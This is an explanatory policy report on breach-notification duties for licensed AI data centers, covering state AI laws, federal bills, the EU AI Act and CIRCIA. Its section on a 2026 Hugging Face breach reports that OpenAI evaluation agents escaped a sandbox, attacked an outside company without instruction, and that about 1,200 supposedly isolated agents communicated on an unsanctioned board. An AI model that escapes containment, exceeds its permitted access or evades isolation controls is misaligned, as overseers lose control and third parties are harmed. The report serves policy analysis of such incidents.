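# Mandatory Notification of Security Breaches at Licensed AI Compute Facilities

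## What is a breach-notification duty, and why attach it to a compute license?

A breach-notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority that someone has defeated a system's security. Hospitals, nuclear plants and defense contractors in the United States already have such duties. A government that licensed the largest AI data centers could write a similar duty into the license. No government appears to license data centers in this way yet, so the material on this subject is a mix of laws that bind other industries, bills and proposals, and argument.

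### The facility and its attackers

A frontier compute facility is a data center with enough AI chips to train or run the most capable AI models. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The company that runs the facility, called the operator, would hold the facility license, a conditional permit to operate that the government can suspend or revoke. A tenant is a company, typically an AI developer, that runs its models on the operator's machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Other companies, such as Meta, mostly use their own data centers. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to those data centers, since an AI company could otherwise avoid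 the rules by classifying its use as internal.

The target that gets the most attention is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model. IAPS values the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also calls the weights uniquely defensible because they run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them, and exfiltration (copying data out of a system without authorization) creates traffic that someone might notice. Transferring one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, or about nine days if an attacker limits the rate to ten megabits per second to avoid detection.

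Other attackers may want control of a training run so they can sabotage the resulting model. Some may want only computing time, which lets them use chips that export controls would stop them from buying. The chips themselves are also worth stealing or tampering with.

A security incident is any event that harms or threatens the security of the facility, its systems or what they hold. A breach is an incident in which an attacker defeats a protection. A near miss is an incident that would have become a breach but for luck or a last remaining safeguard.

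### One breach, three messages

Suppose an intruder enters a facility through its management network, the separate network staff use to control the servers remotely, and copies part of a tenant's weights before an engineer notices the traffic. Three different messages may follow.

A notification is the operator's report to a public authority, which may keep it confidential. It would state when the breach happened, which machines and tenant were involved, how the intruder got in, how much data left the facility, and what the operator still does not know. Officials can compare it with intelligence that the operator never sees.

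Public disclosure is a statement that anyone can read. If the operator is publicly traded, investors will want to know that a breach happened and what it may cost. They don't need the name of the faulty component, and publishing it before a fix exists would help the next intruder.

A peer warning goes to other operators so that they can protect themselves. In this case it might take half a page to list the make of the remote controller, its flaw, the network addresses the intruder used, and the setting operators should change immediately. It can leave out the identities of the victim and the tenant, and whether any weights got out.

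A law can require any one of these messages without the others. The duty at issue here is notification, and the law must define when it begins, because an engineer who sees odd traffic does not yet know whether it is theft. The notification period can begin at reasonable belief, when the known facts make an incident likely, or at confirmation, which may take much longer.

### Why an operator might report too little

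The argument for a notification duty starts with the fact that much of the damage from stolen model weights falls on people other than the victim. The thief takes a copy, so the tenant can go on selling access to its model, and the operator, who never owned the weights, can go on renting out chips. The damage depends on what the thief does next. IAPS argues that private firms underinvest in security because they do not bear all the harm from a breach, which includes harm to national security and to competitors. That argument is about spending on protection, but it applies fairly well to reporting, since reporting also burdens the victim and mostly helps others.

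An operator that reports a breach faces lost staff time, legal fees, scrutiny and perhaps lost customers. Call this burden *c*. Let *b* be what the operator gains from reporting, such as help from the authority, and *B* what everyone else gains. Without a duty to report, the operator reports only when *b* > *c*, but reporting is worthwhile for society when *b* + *B* > *c*. The operator will therefore keep quiet about breaches where *b* < *c* < *b* + *B*, even though the public would want them reported. This range is probably somewhat wider than the formula suggests, because part of *c* is business that moves to a rival, which hurts the operator but is no loss to society.

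No one knows how many breaches fall into the band, because unreported breaches are hard to count. The best-known case is OpenAI's. IAPS recounts that the company chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, having judged that the attacker acted alone and had no link to a foreign government. An intelligence service would have been better placed to judge foreign involvement, but OpenAI was free to decide for itself. The case does not show that OpenAI feared for its reputation.

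The remaining premise is that other operators and governments could use the information. IAPS points out that Chinese state hacking groups have stayed undetected in US networks for months or years. It also describes supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants a backdoor in cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. If several facilities bought the same equipment, the first operator to find the backdoor has information the others need. Governments that received breach reports would understand the threats better and could share declassified intelligence with the companies.

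That last step depends on an authority with enough people to read the reports. If it has too few, a duty can produce more reports without increasing *B*. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven US security regimes, gives a discouraging example from health care. Between 2010 and 2023, the staff who investigate violations of the health privacy law HIPAA shrank by 30 percent, to only 60 investigators at one point, while incidents and complaints rose substantially.

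### The case against

The main objection is that reporting takes defenders' time away from security work, and that the reports accumulate into a collection of secrets attackers would want.

There is at least one official estimate of the burden of reporting. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring regular reports on large AI models and clusters (Federal Register, 2024). BIS expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. That is about 330 hours each if all 15 had to report, which is little for a company that can afford such a cluster. An hour spent on a breach report is more disruptive than an hour spent on these scheduled questionnaires, because the report falls due while the few engineers who must help write it are still trying to get the intruder out.

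The worry that the government would hold a store of secrets that could be stolen is harder to dismiss. BIS called the information it wanted to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. It promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. That promise restrains officials from publishing the information but does not prevent theft. IAPS, which favors reporting, concedes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

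How bad this is depends on what goes into the report. The attacker already knows most of what happened in the attack, but not how the operator noticed him, which holes are still open, or where else the same flaw exists. An authority could leave those details with the operator and have its inspectors read them on site. It would also lower *c* to have a use protection, a rule that nobody may use the report in lawsuits or enforcement against the company that made it. The objection is strong against long, detailed filings to a central database, but much weaker against a short first notice.

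### What a license adds

A legislature could impose the duty by general statute, without a license, and some recent AI laws and bills take this approach. A license adds several things.

One advantage of attaching the duty to a license is that the authority knows which facilities exist, where they are and who runs them, so it can notice when one has reported nothing for years. The list would be short. BIS counted between zero and 15 companies, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks international oversight could concentrate on 5 to 10. HIPAA, by contrast, covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related bodies, far too many for routine visits.

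A license can also name the officer who must file the report. In a large company, the security team, the lawyers and the people who deal with the tenant may each know part of what happened. Naming an officer makes one person clearly responsible for combining what they know.

The evidence for inspection is fairly good. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US health department at first relied on companies' own assessments of their compliance with HIPAA, then found widespread noncompliance when it began to audit a sample. The Defense Department had let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Both cases concern protective measures rather than breach reports, but companies are probably no more candid about breaches than about their protections. Reporting can in turn guide inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory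 Commission (NRC) uses reported events to decide which facilities to inspect more closely.

Finally, the authority can take the license away. The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a nuclear plant's license, and the company cannot operate the plant without one. A firm that does classified government work can avoid the rules by giving up its contracts, but the holder of a facility license would have to close the facility.

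This threat is weaker than it may seem. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in the regimes they studied use penalties sparingly and mostly want the company to fix the problem. Suspending a frontier compute facility would also shut down tenants who had done nothing wrong, so a regulator would hesitate, and operators would know it. Regulators would have to rely mostly on smaller sanctions, such as fines or a ban on adding chips. A heavier threat also gives operators more reason to conceal a breach. And a license requirement can be enforced only while the law behind it remains in effect. The legal authority for the US security rules on chemical facilities expired in 2023, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

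### How far licensing has got

The idea grew out of proposals to regulate compute providers, the companies that supply computing power for AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a scheme modeled on banking rules, in which providers would verify the identities of their largest customers, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department. Egan and Heim noted that a government cannot recall an exported chip, whereas a provider can cut off cloud access at any moment. A year later, Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for providers, who would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, deny computing power to those who break the rules.

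Belfield came closer to proposing a license. He suggested that governments let a company accumulate large concentrations of advanced chips only if it complies with regulation. His proposal includes audits of the largest data centers and, in time, inspections. He sorts the duties of AI companies into four groups: announcing frontier training runs, describing security measures, reporting large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety tests. None of the four includes a duty to report security breaches.

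The BIS proposal of September 2024 would have created something like a register. It covered anyone in the United States who planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or who acquired a cluster with internal networking above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would reach that maximum, and at full theoretical speed it would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days.

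Those questions had to cover the physical and cyber protections around training and model weights. The text did not explicitly require anyone to report a breach, though a catch-all topic on risks to national security would have let BIS ask about one. Even then, the schedule was too slow for breach reporting, since BIS might not have learned of a theft on April 16 until after the next notification date, July 15.

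The proposal seems to have died, and there is no sign of a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, listed it as not finalized in November 2024. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's briefing, reports that the executive order that required Commerce to write it has been repealed.

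Two U.S. export-control efforts came close to this idea, but they concerned permission to ship chips, not permission to run a facility. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped advanced chips for most countries but let a provider get more if it met security standards and accepted strict reporting rules, according to Jenner & Block. Commerce announced on May 12, 2025, three days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a later draft that linked export licenses to planned computing capacity. Commerce withdrew that draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

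IAPS proposes that companies share information about both incidents and near misses with governments. In the United States, it wants the Department of Homeland Security to cover relevant AI data centers in its rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). If that doesn't happen, it suggests a voluntary framework for sharing intelligence. It would also require incident reports through federal procurement. Procurement requirements need no new license, but they apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

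Mitch and colleagues sketch three compliance regimes for AI security, all hypothetical:

| Regime | Legal basis | Who must comply | Incident reports | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | New act of Congress | Developers, in tiers set by training compute | Significant incidents within 72 hours of discovery; lesser ones in quarterly summaries | Fines; suspension of training or deployment |
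| Authorization for federal use | White House guidance and procurement rules | Developers whose models federal agencies use | A condition of keeping the authorization | Loss of the authorization |
| Industry certification | Rules of a consortium | Developers who join | Prompt reports after certification | Loss of the certificate, made public |

Under a fourth option, companies handle their own security and exchange information voluntarily. Mitch and colleagues expect the government-enforced regime to provide the most security and to place the greatest burden on industry. This ranking is a judgment, because they also say that the public data on existing regimes are too limited to show which approach gives the best security.

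The example penalties in the government-enforced regime put late incident reporting in the mildest class, at $100,000 to $500,000 per infraction, which a company with a frontier cluster would hardly notice. All three regimes also bind AI developers, whereas a facility license would bind operators, who see different things. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider has billing data and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware, but cannot check the finer details of a workload without access to the customer's code and data. An operator may therefore be the first to see terabytes leaving the facility but still need the customer to identify the data.

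## Which AI laws and bills already require reports of security breaches?

Three US states and the European Union have laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents. Members of Congress introduced at least four bills on the subject between June and September 2026. These laws and bills cover companies that develop or supply AI models, not data centers as such. They are still the closest precedent for a breach-reporting condition in a facility license, because their drafters had to decide what counts as a reportable breach when a model is at risk.

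### The three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all place the reporting duty on frontier developers. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. BIS used the same training threshold in its 2024 proposal.

These companies must report any "critical safety incident." Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws give this term the same definition. It has four categories:

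- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

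The law doesn't require reports of most weight thefts, because its category on weights covers only those that cause injury. When the engineer in the earlier example notices a tenant's weights leaving the facility, nobody has been hurt yet, so the tenant doesn't have to report the theft. It becomes reportable only if it later leads to an injury that someone can trace to the stolen copy. A theft may never become reportable if the thief sells the weights or studies them to build a competing model.

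Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft even when no harm has followed. They argue that if companies had to report only massive damage or loss of life, the government would learn little that it would not already know. Their proposal seems right, because officials could still act on the information before the theft leads to harm. A narrower definition of what must be reported would, however, keep the number of reports low and reduce the burden on small agencies.

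Reporting deadlines differ by state. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services after discovering it, and 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours to report to an office in its Department of Financial Services. That requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois is the first state to also require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026).

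According to Arnold and Llerena, the reports must contain little more than the date and a brief summary. They also object that some of the state laws restrict what a state may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. A state agency can rarely act on a national security threat, so if the information stays there, the company's effort in reporting it produces little benefit.

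Congress may also override state laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious test of the state definition came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful unreleased model. According to Arnold and Llerena, its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face,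 a public platform for AI models and datasets, apparently without any human telling them to.

The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected a significant breach and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on July 21.

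The three state laws probably did not require OpenAI to report this incident. New York's law was not yet in effect, but the main doubt is whether the incident met the definition of a reportable incident, which is the same in all three laws. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was small, so only the category on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each element of that category and find it uncertain whether the incident met it.

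The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. But deception is hard to establish when it depends on an AI agent's intentions, and the agents may simply have used every means available to solve the task. The facts public in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

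Later evidence somewhat strengthens the case on this element. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents subverted a control by communicating when they should have been isolated, but they didn't necessarily deceive anyone.

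The incident must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. OpenAI could claim this exception because the incident happened during an evaluation, but the exception probably does not apply. The evaluation used a benchmark called ExploitGym, which was meant to measure offensive skill on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to find out whether the agents would attack a real company.

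The hardest element to meet is that the behavior must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that hundreds of agents breaking into a company without instructions demonstrate such a risk. Arnold and Llerena answer that most improvements in capability raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that an attack with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

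The law requires a report only if all of the elements hold, so a company's lawyers can advise against reporting if they find serious doubt about just one. A company may also be unable to determine whether all of them hold without the investigation that a report is supposed to trigger, which is Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the law.

A law might not have been needed to make OpenAI disclose this incident quickly, but the company chose what to reveal. It went public a day after it identified its agents, faster than the ordinary deadline in either California or New York. In late July outsiders still did not know how hard the sandbox had been to escape, how OpenAI had detected the breach, or whether similar incidents had come before. OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports on August 26, about five weeks later. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, companies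 that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet, which rewards silence. OpenAI used the same discretion in 2023 when it decided not to notify the authorities of a breach.

### Four bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the four categories from the state laws but removes the injury requirement for weights and loss of control. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House, has a longer list that includes dangerous capabilities as well as breaches.

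Two Senate bills would work through Pentagon contracts. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026. She and Senator Jim Banks later introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which The Vanguard USA (2026) summarizes.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | S. 4656 | S. 5601 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates by capability or other thresholds | Companies that develop or provide a frontier model to the Pentagon | Companies with, or seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, subject to a research-spending test |
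| Weight theft | Reportable without harm | Reportable without harm | Reportable without harm | Reportable if material |
| Attempts and near misses | Not listed | Attempted theft with a credible prospect of success; near misses | Credible evidence of attempts or of material vulnerabilities | Suspected material incidents |
| Main deadline | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | 72 hours from discovery | With each bid, then at least every 90 days |
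| Other deadlines | 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Expedited if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | 7 days for other vulnerabilities and for dangerous model behavior | 72 hours for an acute national security risk |
| Recipient | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce Department | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Defense Department |
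| Introduced | July 2026 | June 2026 | June 2, 2026 | September 29, 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, because agents that escape a sandbox and attack a third party look like a loss of control. The bill does not define that phrase, so this is open to dispute. If OpenAI first had grounds on July 20 for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred, its report would have been due on July 23. The report would have needed to give the date, explain why the event was a critical safety incident, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The Commerce Department could require more information by regulation.

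Commerce would have to restrict these reports to staff who need them. Starting in 2028, it would give Congress and the president an anonymized annual summary. A state attorney general who opts in would receive the reports and could sue developers that fail to file them.

The AI Incident Reporting Act allows more time to report but covers more incidents. It is the only one of the four with an explicit near-miss clause. The clause applies only when a serious incident was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as a third party's conduct or luck. It doesn't apply if the last working safeguard stopped the intruder. If the intruder was trying to steal weights, the Act's separate wording on attempts may cover the case, but only when the developer reasonably assesses that the attempt had a credible prospect of success.

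Moran's bill also gives developers the strongest protection against having their reports used against them. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and the report would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A plaintiff or prosecutor could still prove the same facts from independent sources. The reporting section of the FRONTIER Act contains no such protection.

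As part of this protection, the bill bars any government from using the reported information to regulate the developer that sent it. The same clause would cause difficulties in a facility license. If an operator reported that intruders had come in through an insecure management network, it could argue that the authority may not use the report to tighten the conditions of its license. The bill does let agencies use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. This exception would probably allow an order to fix the flaw, but it would be better to state that explicitly in the license.

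Of the four, S. 4656 comes closest to describing what can go wrong in a data center. Its reportable incidents include a compromise of the hardware, cloud or software supply chain behind a model, if the compromise could affect what the Pentagon receives. A backdoor in a batch of servers would therefore be reportable before anyone used it to steal anything. The bill also covers tampering with training data or saved copies of a model, and attempts by a foreign adversary to gain access through employees.

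Because the bill is so broad, a flaw that would let an intruder copy a model's weights seems to fall under both the 72-hour deadline for certain incidents and the 7-day deadline for vulnerabilities in general. The Defense Department would have to resolve this overlap in the guidance that the bill requires it to issue within 90 days. The department would also pass each report to at least six government offices, including the contracting officer, Cyber Command and the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency.

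S. 5601 would require suppliers to describe any material incidents and their security measures, such as how they vet staff and prevent the theft of model weights. They would file this description with a bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. Only an acute national security risk would trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline, so a supplier that judged a breach to be serious but not acute might wait almost three months to report it. The quarterly schedule in the BIS proposal had the same weakness.

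### Where the bills stand

None of the four bills appears to have got beyond committee. Both Senate bills went to the Armed Services Committee. All four will lapse unless they pass before the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, as Mondaq reports. The order covers models, not facilities, but it suggests that the administration has little interest in requiring licenses.

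If the Pentagon provisions become law, it will most likely be through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. Section 1513 of the act for fiscal year 2026 already orders the Defense Department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys, and to add it to its contract rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the framework will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Operators host AI, so this is one of the few provisions that apply to them directly. However, it covers protective measures and doesn't require operators to report breaches.

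Members of Congress proposed several related provisions for fiscal year 2027, most of them weaker than the bills. *Insider Threat Risk Assessment and Voluntary Guidance for Certain Artificial Intelligence Contractors* (2026), a House amendment from Representative Ronny Jackson, would have the department advise AI contractors on espionage and insider threats without requiring them to report anything. Senators Adam Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment on collaboration against AI security threats, which the Senate left on the table.

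A separate draft, described in the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, came closer to a reporting system. It would let Defense Department and contractor personnel report AI incidents and exploitable weaknesses to a program run by a designated official. It mainly covers incidents in which an AI system causes unintended harm, breaks out of its guardrails or performs badly, so a theft of model weights would not fit well.

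In mid-November 2026, the House and Senate still had to agree on a common text of the 2027 act. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain and politically complicated, mostly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. Bargaining that has little to do with AI may decide whether the final text keeps any AI reporting duty.

### The European duty

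Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The act does not say how many days that means. It defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of weights is not on the list, so a provider could argue from the text alone, much as in California, that a theft with no known consequences does not count.

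The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply, deals with both problems. It sets a deadline for the initial report according to what happened:

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
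| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a stolen model is shorter than the deadline for reporting a death. A plausible reason is that a cybersecurity breach may still be under way, and other companies may be vulnerable to the same attack. After the initial report, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

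Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. The United States could learn from the EU about a breach at an American company before passing its own reporting law.

Suppose a developer realizes at noon on a Monday that someone has probably copied its weights, and nobody has been hurt. The three state laws would not require a report. The FRONTIER Act would require one by noon on Thursday, as would S. 4656 if the developer supplied the Pentagon with a frontier model. A signatory of the European code would have until Saturday. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the deadline would be the following Monday. S. 5601 would require a report by Thursday if the risk were acute, but otherwise might not require one for weeks. Of the rules that would require a report, only the European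 code is in operation today, and signing it is voluntary.

### When the operator only hosts the model

If the operator in that example had noticed the theft before the developer did, neither the state laws nor Article 55 would have required it to report the theft, since it merely hosts someone else's model. The European act does require providers to protect a model's physical infrastructure, but that duty falls on the company behind the model, even when another company owns the building.

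The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, even for operators that are also frontier developers. Its 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred "with respect to a frontier model of such developer." A cloud company that trains its own frontier models would have to report the theft of those models, but not the theft of a tenant's model from the same facility.

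The AI Incident Reporting Act is worded more loosely. A covered developer must report activity related to "a covered model," which could be read to include a tenant's model. A company that only rents out machines would still not have to report anything.

S. 4656 goes further, with a contract clause that would cover incidents involving any model the contractor has developed, trained, hosted or provided. So a cloud company that sold the Pentagon access to a frontier model might have to report a breach of another model it hosts. But the bill counts a company as a covered contractor only if it develops or provides a frontier model to the Pentagon. If a company only hosts a model, its agreement would be a covered contract but the company would not be a covered contractor, which may be a drafting oversight.

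S. 5601 might also cover some operators because of the models they use. According to The Vanguard USA, it applies to any company above the Pentagon contract threshold that uses a model whose developer spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. This would include large suppliers that build on another company's model, but not a facility with no Pentagon business.

Operators and tenants can close part of the gap with a contract that requires the operator to tell the tenant about any intrusion. The tenant's deadline then starts once it knows enough. But the public authority still has to wait for the operator to notify the tenant under the contract, and then for the tenant to make its own judgment. In the Hugging Face breach, knowledge was split between companies. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and could describe the attack, but OpenAI was the one able to identify the agents,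 which it did four days after Hugging Face had gone public. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the state AI laws would not have required it, as the host under attack, to tell anyone.

Some attacks on a facility may also involve no model. An intruder might steal computing time, or tamper with equipment before any tenant has moved in. The definitions in the state laws and the House bills are based on models and their weights, so they would cover neither attack. Laws that were not written for AI, above all the federal rule on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, determine whether the operator must report such an attack.

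## How do general cyber reporting laws treat data centers?

General cyber reporting laws apply to companies based on their industry and size, so they can cover an operator that has never trained a model. The main one in the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), would probably cover a company that owns a single large AI data center. It doesn't bind anyone yet because the final rule that puts it into effect is still under review. The EU's NIS2 directive and India's rules name data center companies, while Australia's rules cover only some of them.

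### CIRCIA is waiting for its final rule

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, largely in response to two attacks. In one, intruders tampered with software updates from SolarWinds. The other compromised Kaseya, which provides IT services to other firms. Each attack exposed many organizations through a single supplier, and the government needed reports from the victims to learn the extent of the damage.

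The act leaves the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA proposed a rule in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). The final rule was due by October 2025, but CISA missed that date and then its own targets of May and September 2026.

The final text went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its provisions and effective date remain unknown. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027, but treats the terms of the 2024 proposal as settled. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the act itself fixes many features of the reporting system, which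 CISA is unlikely to change. The act sets deadlines of 72 hours for reporting incidents and 24 hours for reporting ransom payments, but the list of companies that must report is much less certain.

### Would the proposal cover a company with one data center?

The proposal applies to companies that belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and either exceed a size limit or meet one of the criteria written for particular industries.

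The first test excludes few companies. CISA bases its sector descriptions on planning documents that industry and government wrote together, which include restaurants, funeral homes and movie theaters in critical infrastructure sectors. CISA lists law firms, advertising agencies, think tanks and political parties as examples of organizations that generally fall outside these sectors. A company that rents out computing power would fit easily into the information technology sector.

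CISA's proposal uses the size limit that the Small Business Administration (SBA) sets for each line of business. For computing infrastructure and hosting companies, that limit was $40 million in annual receipts when CISA wrote the proposal. If an operator rented out each chip around the clock at $2 an hour, it would earn about $17,500 per chip a year and pass the limit with roughly 2,300 chips. A facility with 100,000 chips would earn about $1.75 billion, more than 40 times the limit. The $2 price is an assumption, but a frontier compute facility would be too large to count as a small business at any plausible price.

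The one exception is an independent company that has just installed its chips and has no paying tenants. The SBA averages a company's receipts over several years, or over its whole life if it is younger than that. The new company would therefore still count as small, even though someone could already be tampering with its equipment. A subsidiary of a large cloud company would probably not count as small, because the SBA includes the receipts of affiliated companies.

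None of the industry criteria mentions data centers. An operator below the size limit would still have to report if, for example, it knowingly supplied IT services to the federal government or handled sensitive defense information under a Pentagon contract. A small operator with only private tenants might meet none of the criteria.

The duty to report would fall on the company. CISA explains that buildings and facilities are not "entities" under the act, so an operator with six data centers would be one reporting company. Under a facility license, by contrast, each site would have its own conditions and reporting history.

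### What makes an incident "substantial"?

A company would have to report only "substantial" incidents. The event must first have actually jeopardized an information system, or the data in it, without lawful authority. It must then have led to at least one of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes
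- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorized access to its systems, or to nonpublic information in them, through a compromised supplier such as a cloud provider, or through the supply chain

The proposal's definition of information systems includes industrial controls. An attack on a data center's cooling controls could therefore be reportable, even if the intruder never accessed the servers.

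Secretly copying model weights would also qualify, even though it interrupts no service. CISA says that a large data breach or other "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically be a substantial loss of confidentiality. It would usually treat an outsider's persistent access to a system the same way, and might do so even for brief access to privileged credentials. The type and volume of the data matter, and terabytes of weights from a frontier model should easily qualify on both. On this point, the proposal is better than the three state AI laws, which apply only after an injury.

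It is harder to determine who must report an incident. In the example from the first section, the intruder came in through the operator's own management network. This breached the confidentiality of the operator's systems, so the operator must report. If the rule covers the tenant, it must also report, because the intruder reached its data through a compromised hosting provider. The proposal sets no minimum level of harm for access gained this way.

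Now suppose the intruder had stolen the password of one of the tenant's engineers and copied the weights through the tenant's own account. The intruder would have looked like a legitimate user to the operator, which might have suffered no loss. CISA states that a hosting provider need not report an incident merely because it harmed a customer. The provider must report only if the rule covers the provider and the provider itself suffers a substantial incident. The tenant would then be the only company with a duty to report, even if the operator's staff saw the traffic first.

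A large AI developer would probably exceed the size limit, so the government would often get a report eventually. But the reporting period would start when the tenant reasonably believed a theft had occurred, and the proposal does not require the operator to tell the tenant what it saw.

The rule does not cover near misses. Congress limited the act to events that actually jeopardize a system, and removed words that would have covered events that "imminently" do so. CISA says companies would not normally report blocked phishing emails, failed attempts to gain access, or malware quarantined by antivirus software. It also leaves out successful intrusions through a known flaw if the company is watching for them and removes the attacker before he does much more.

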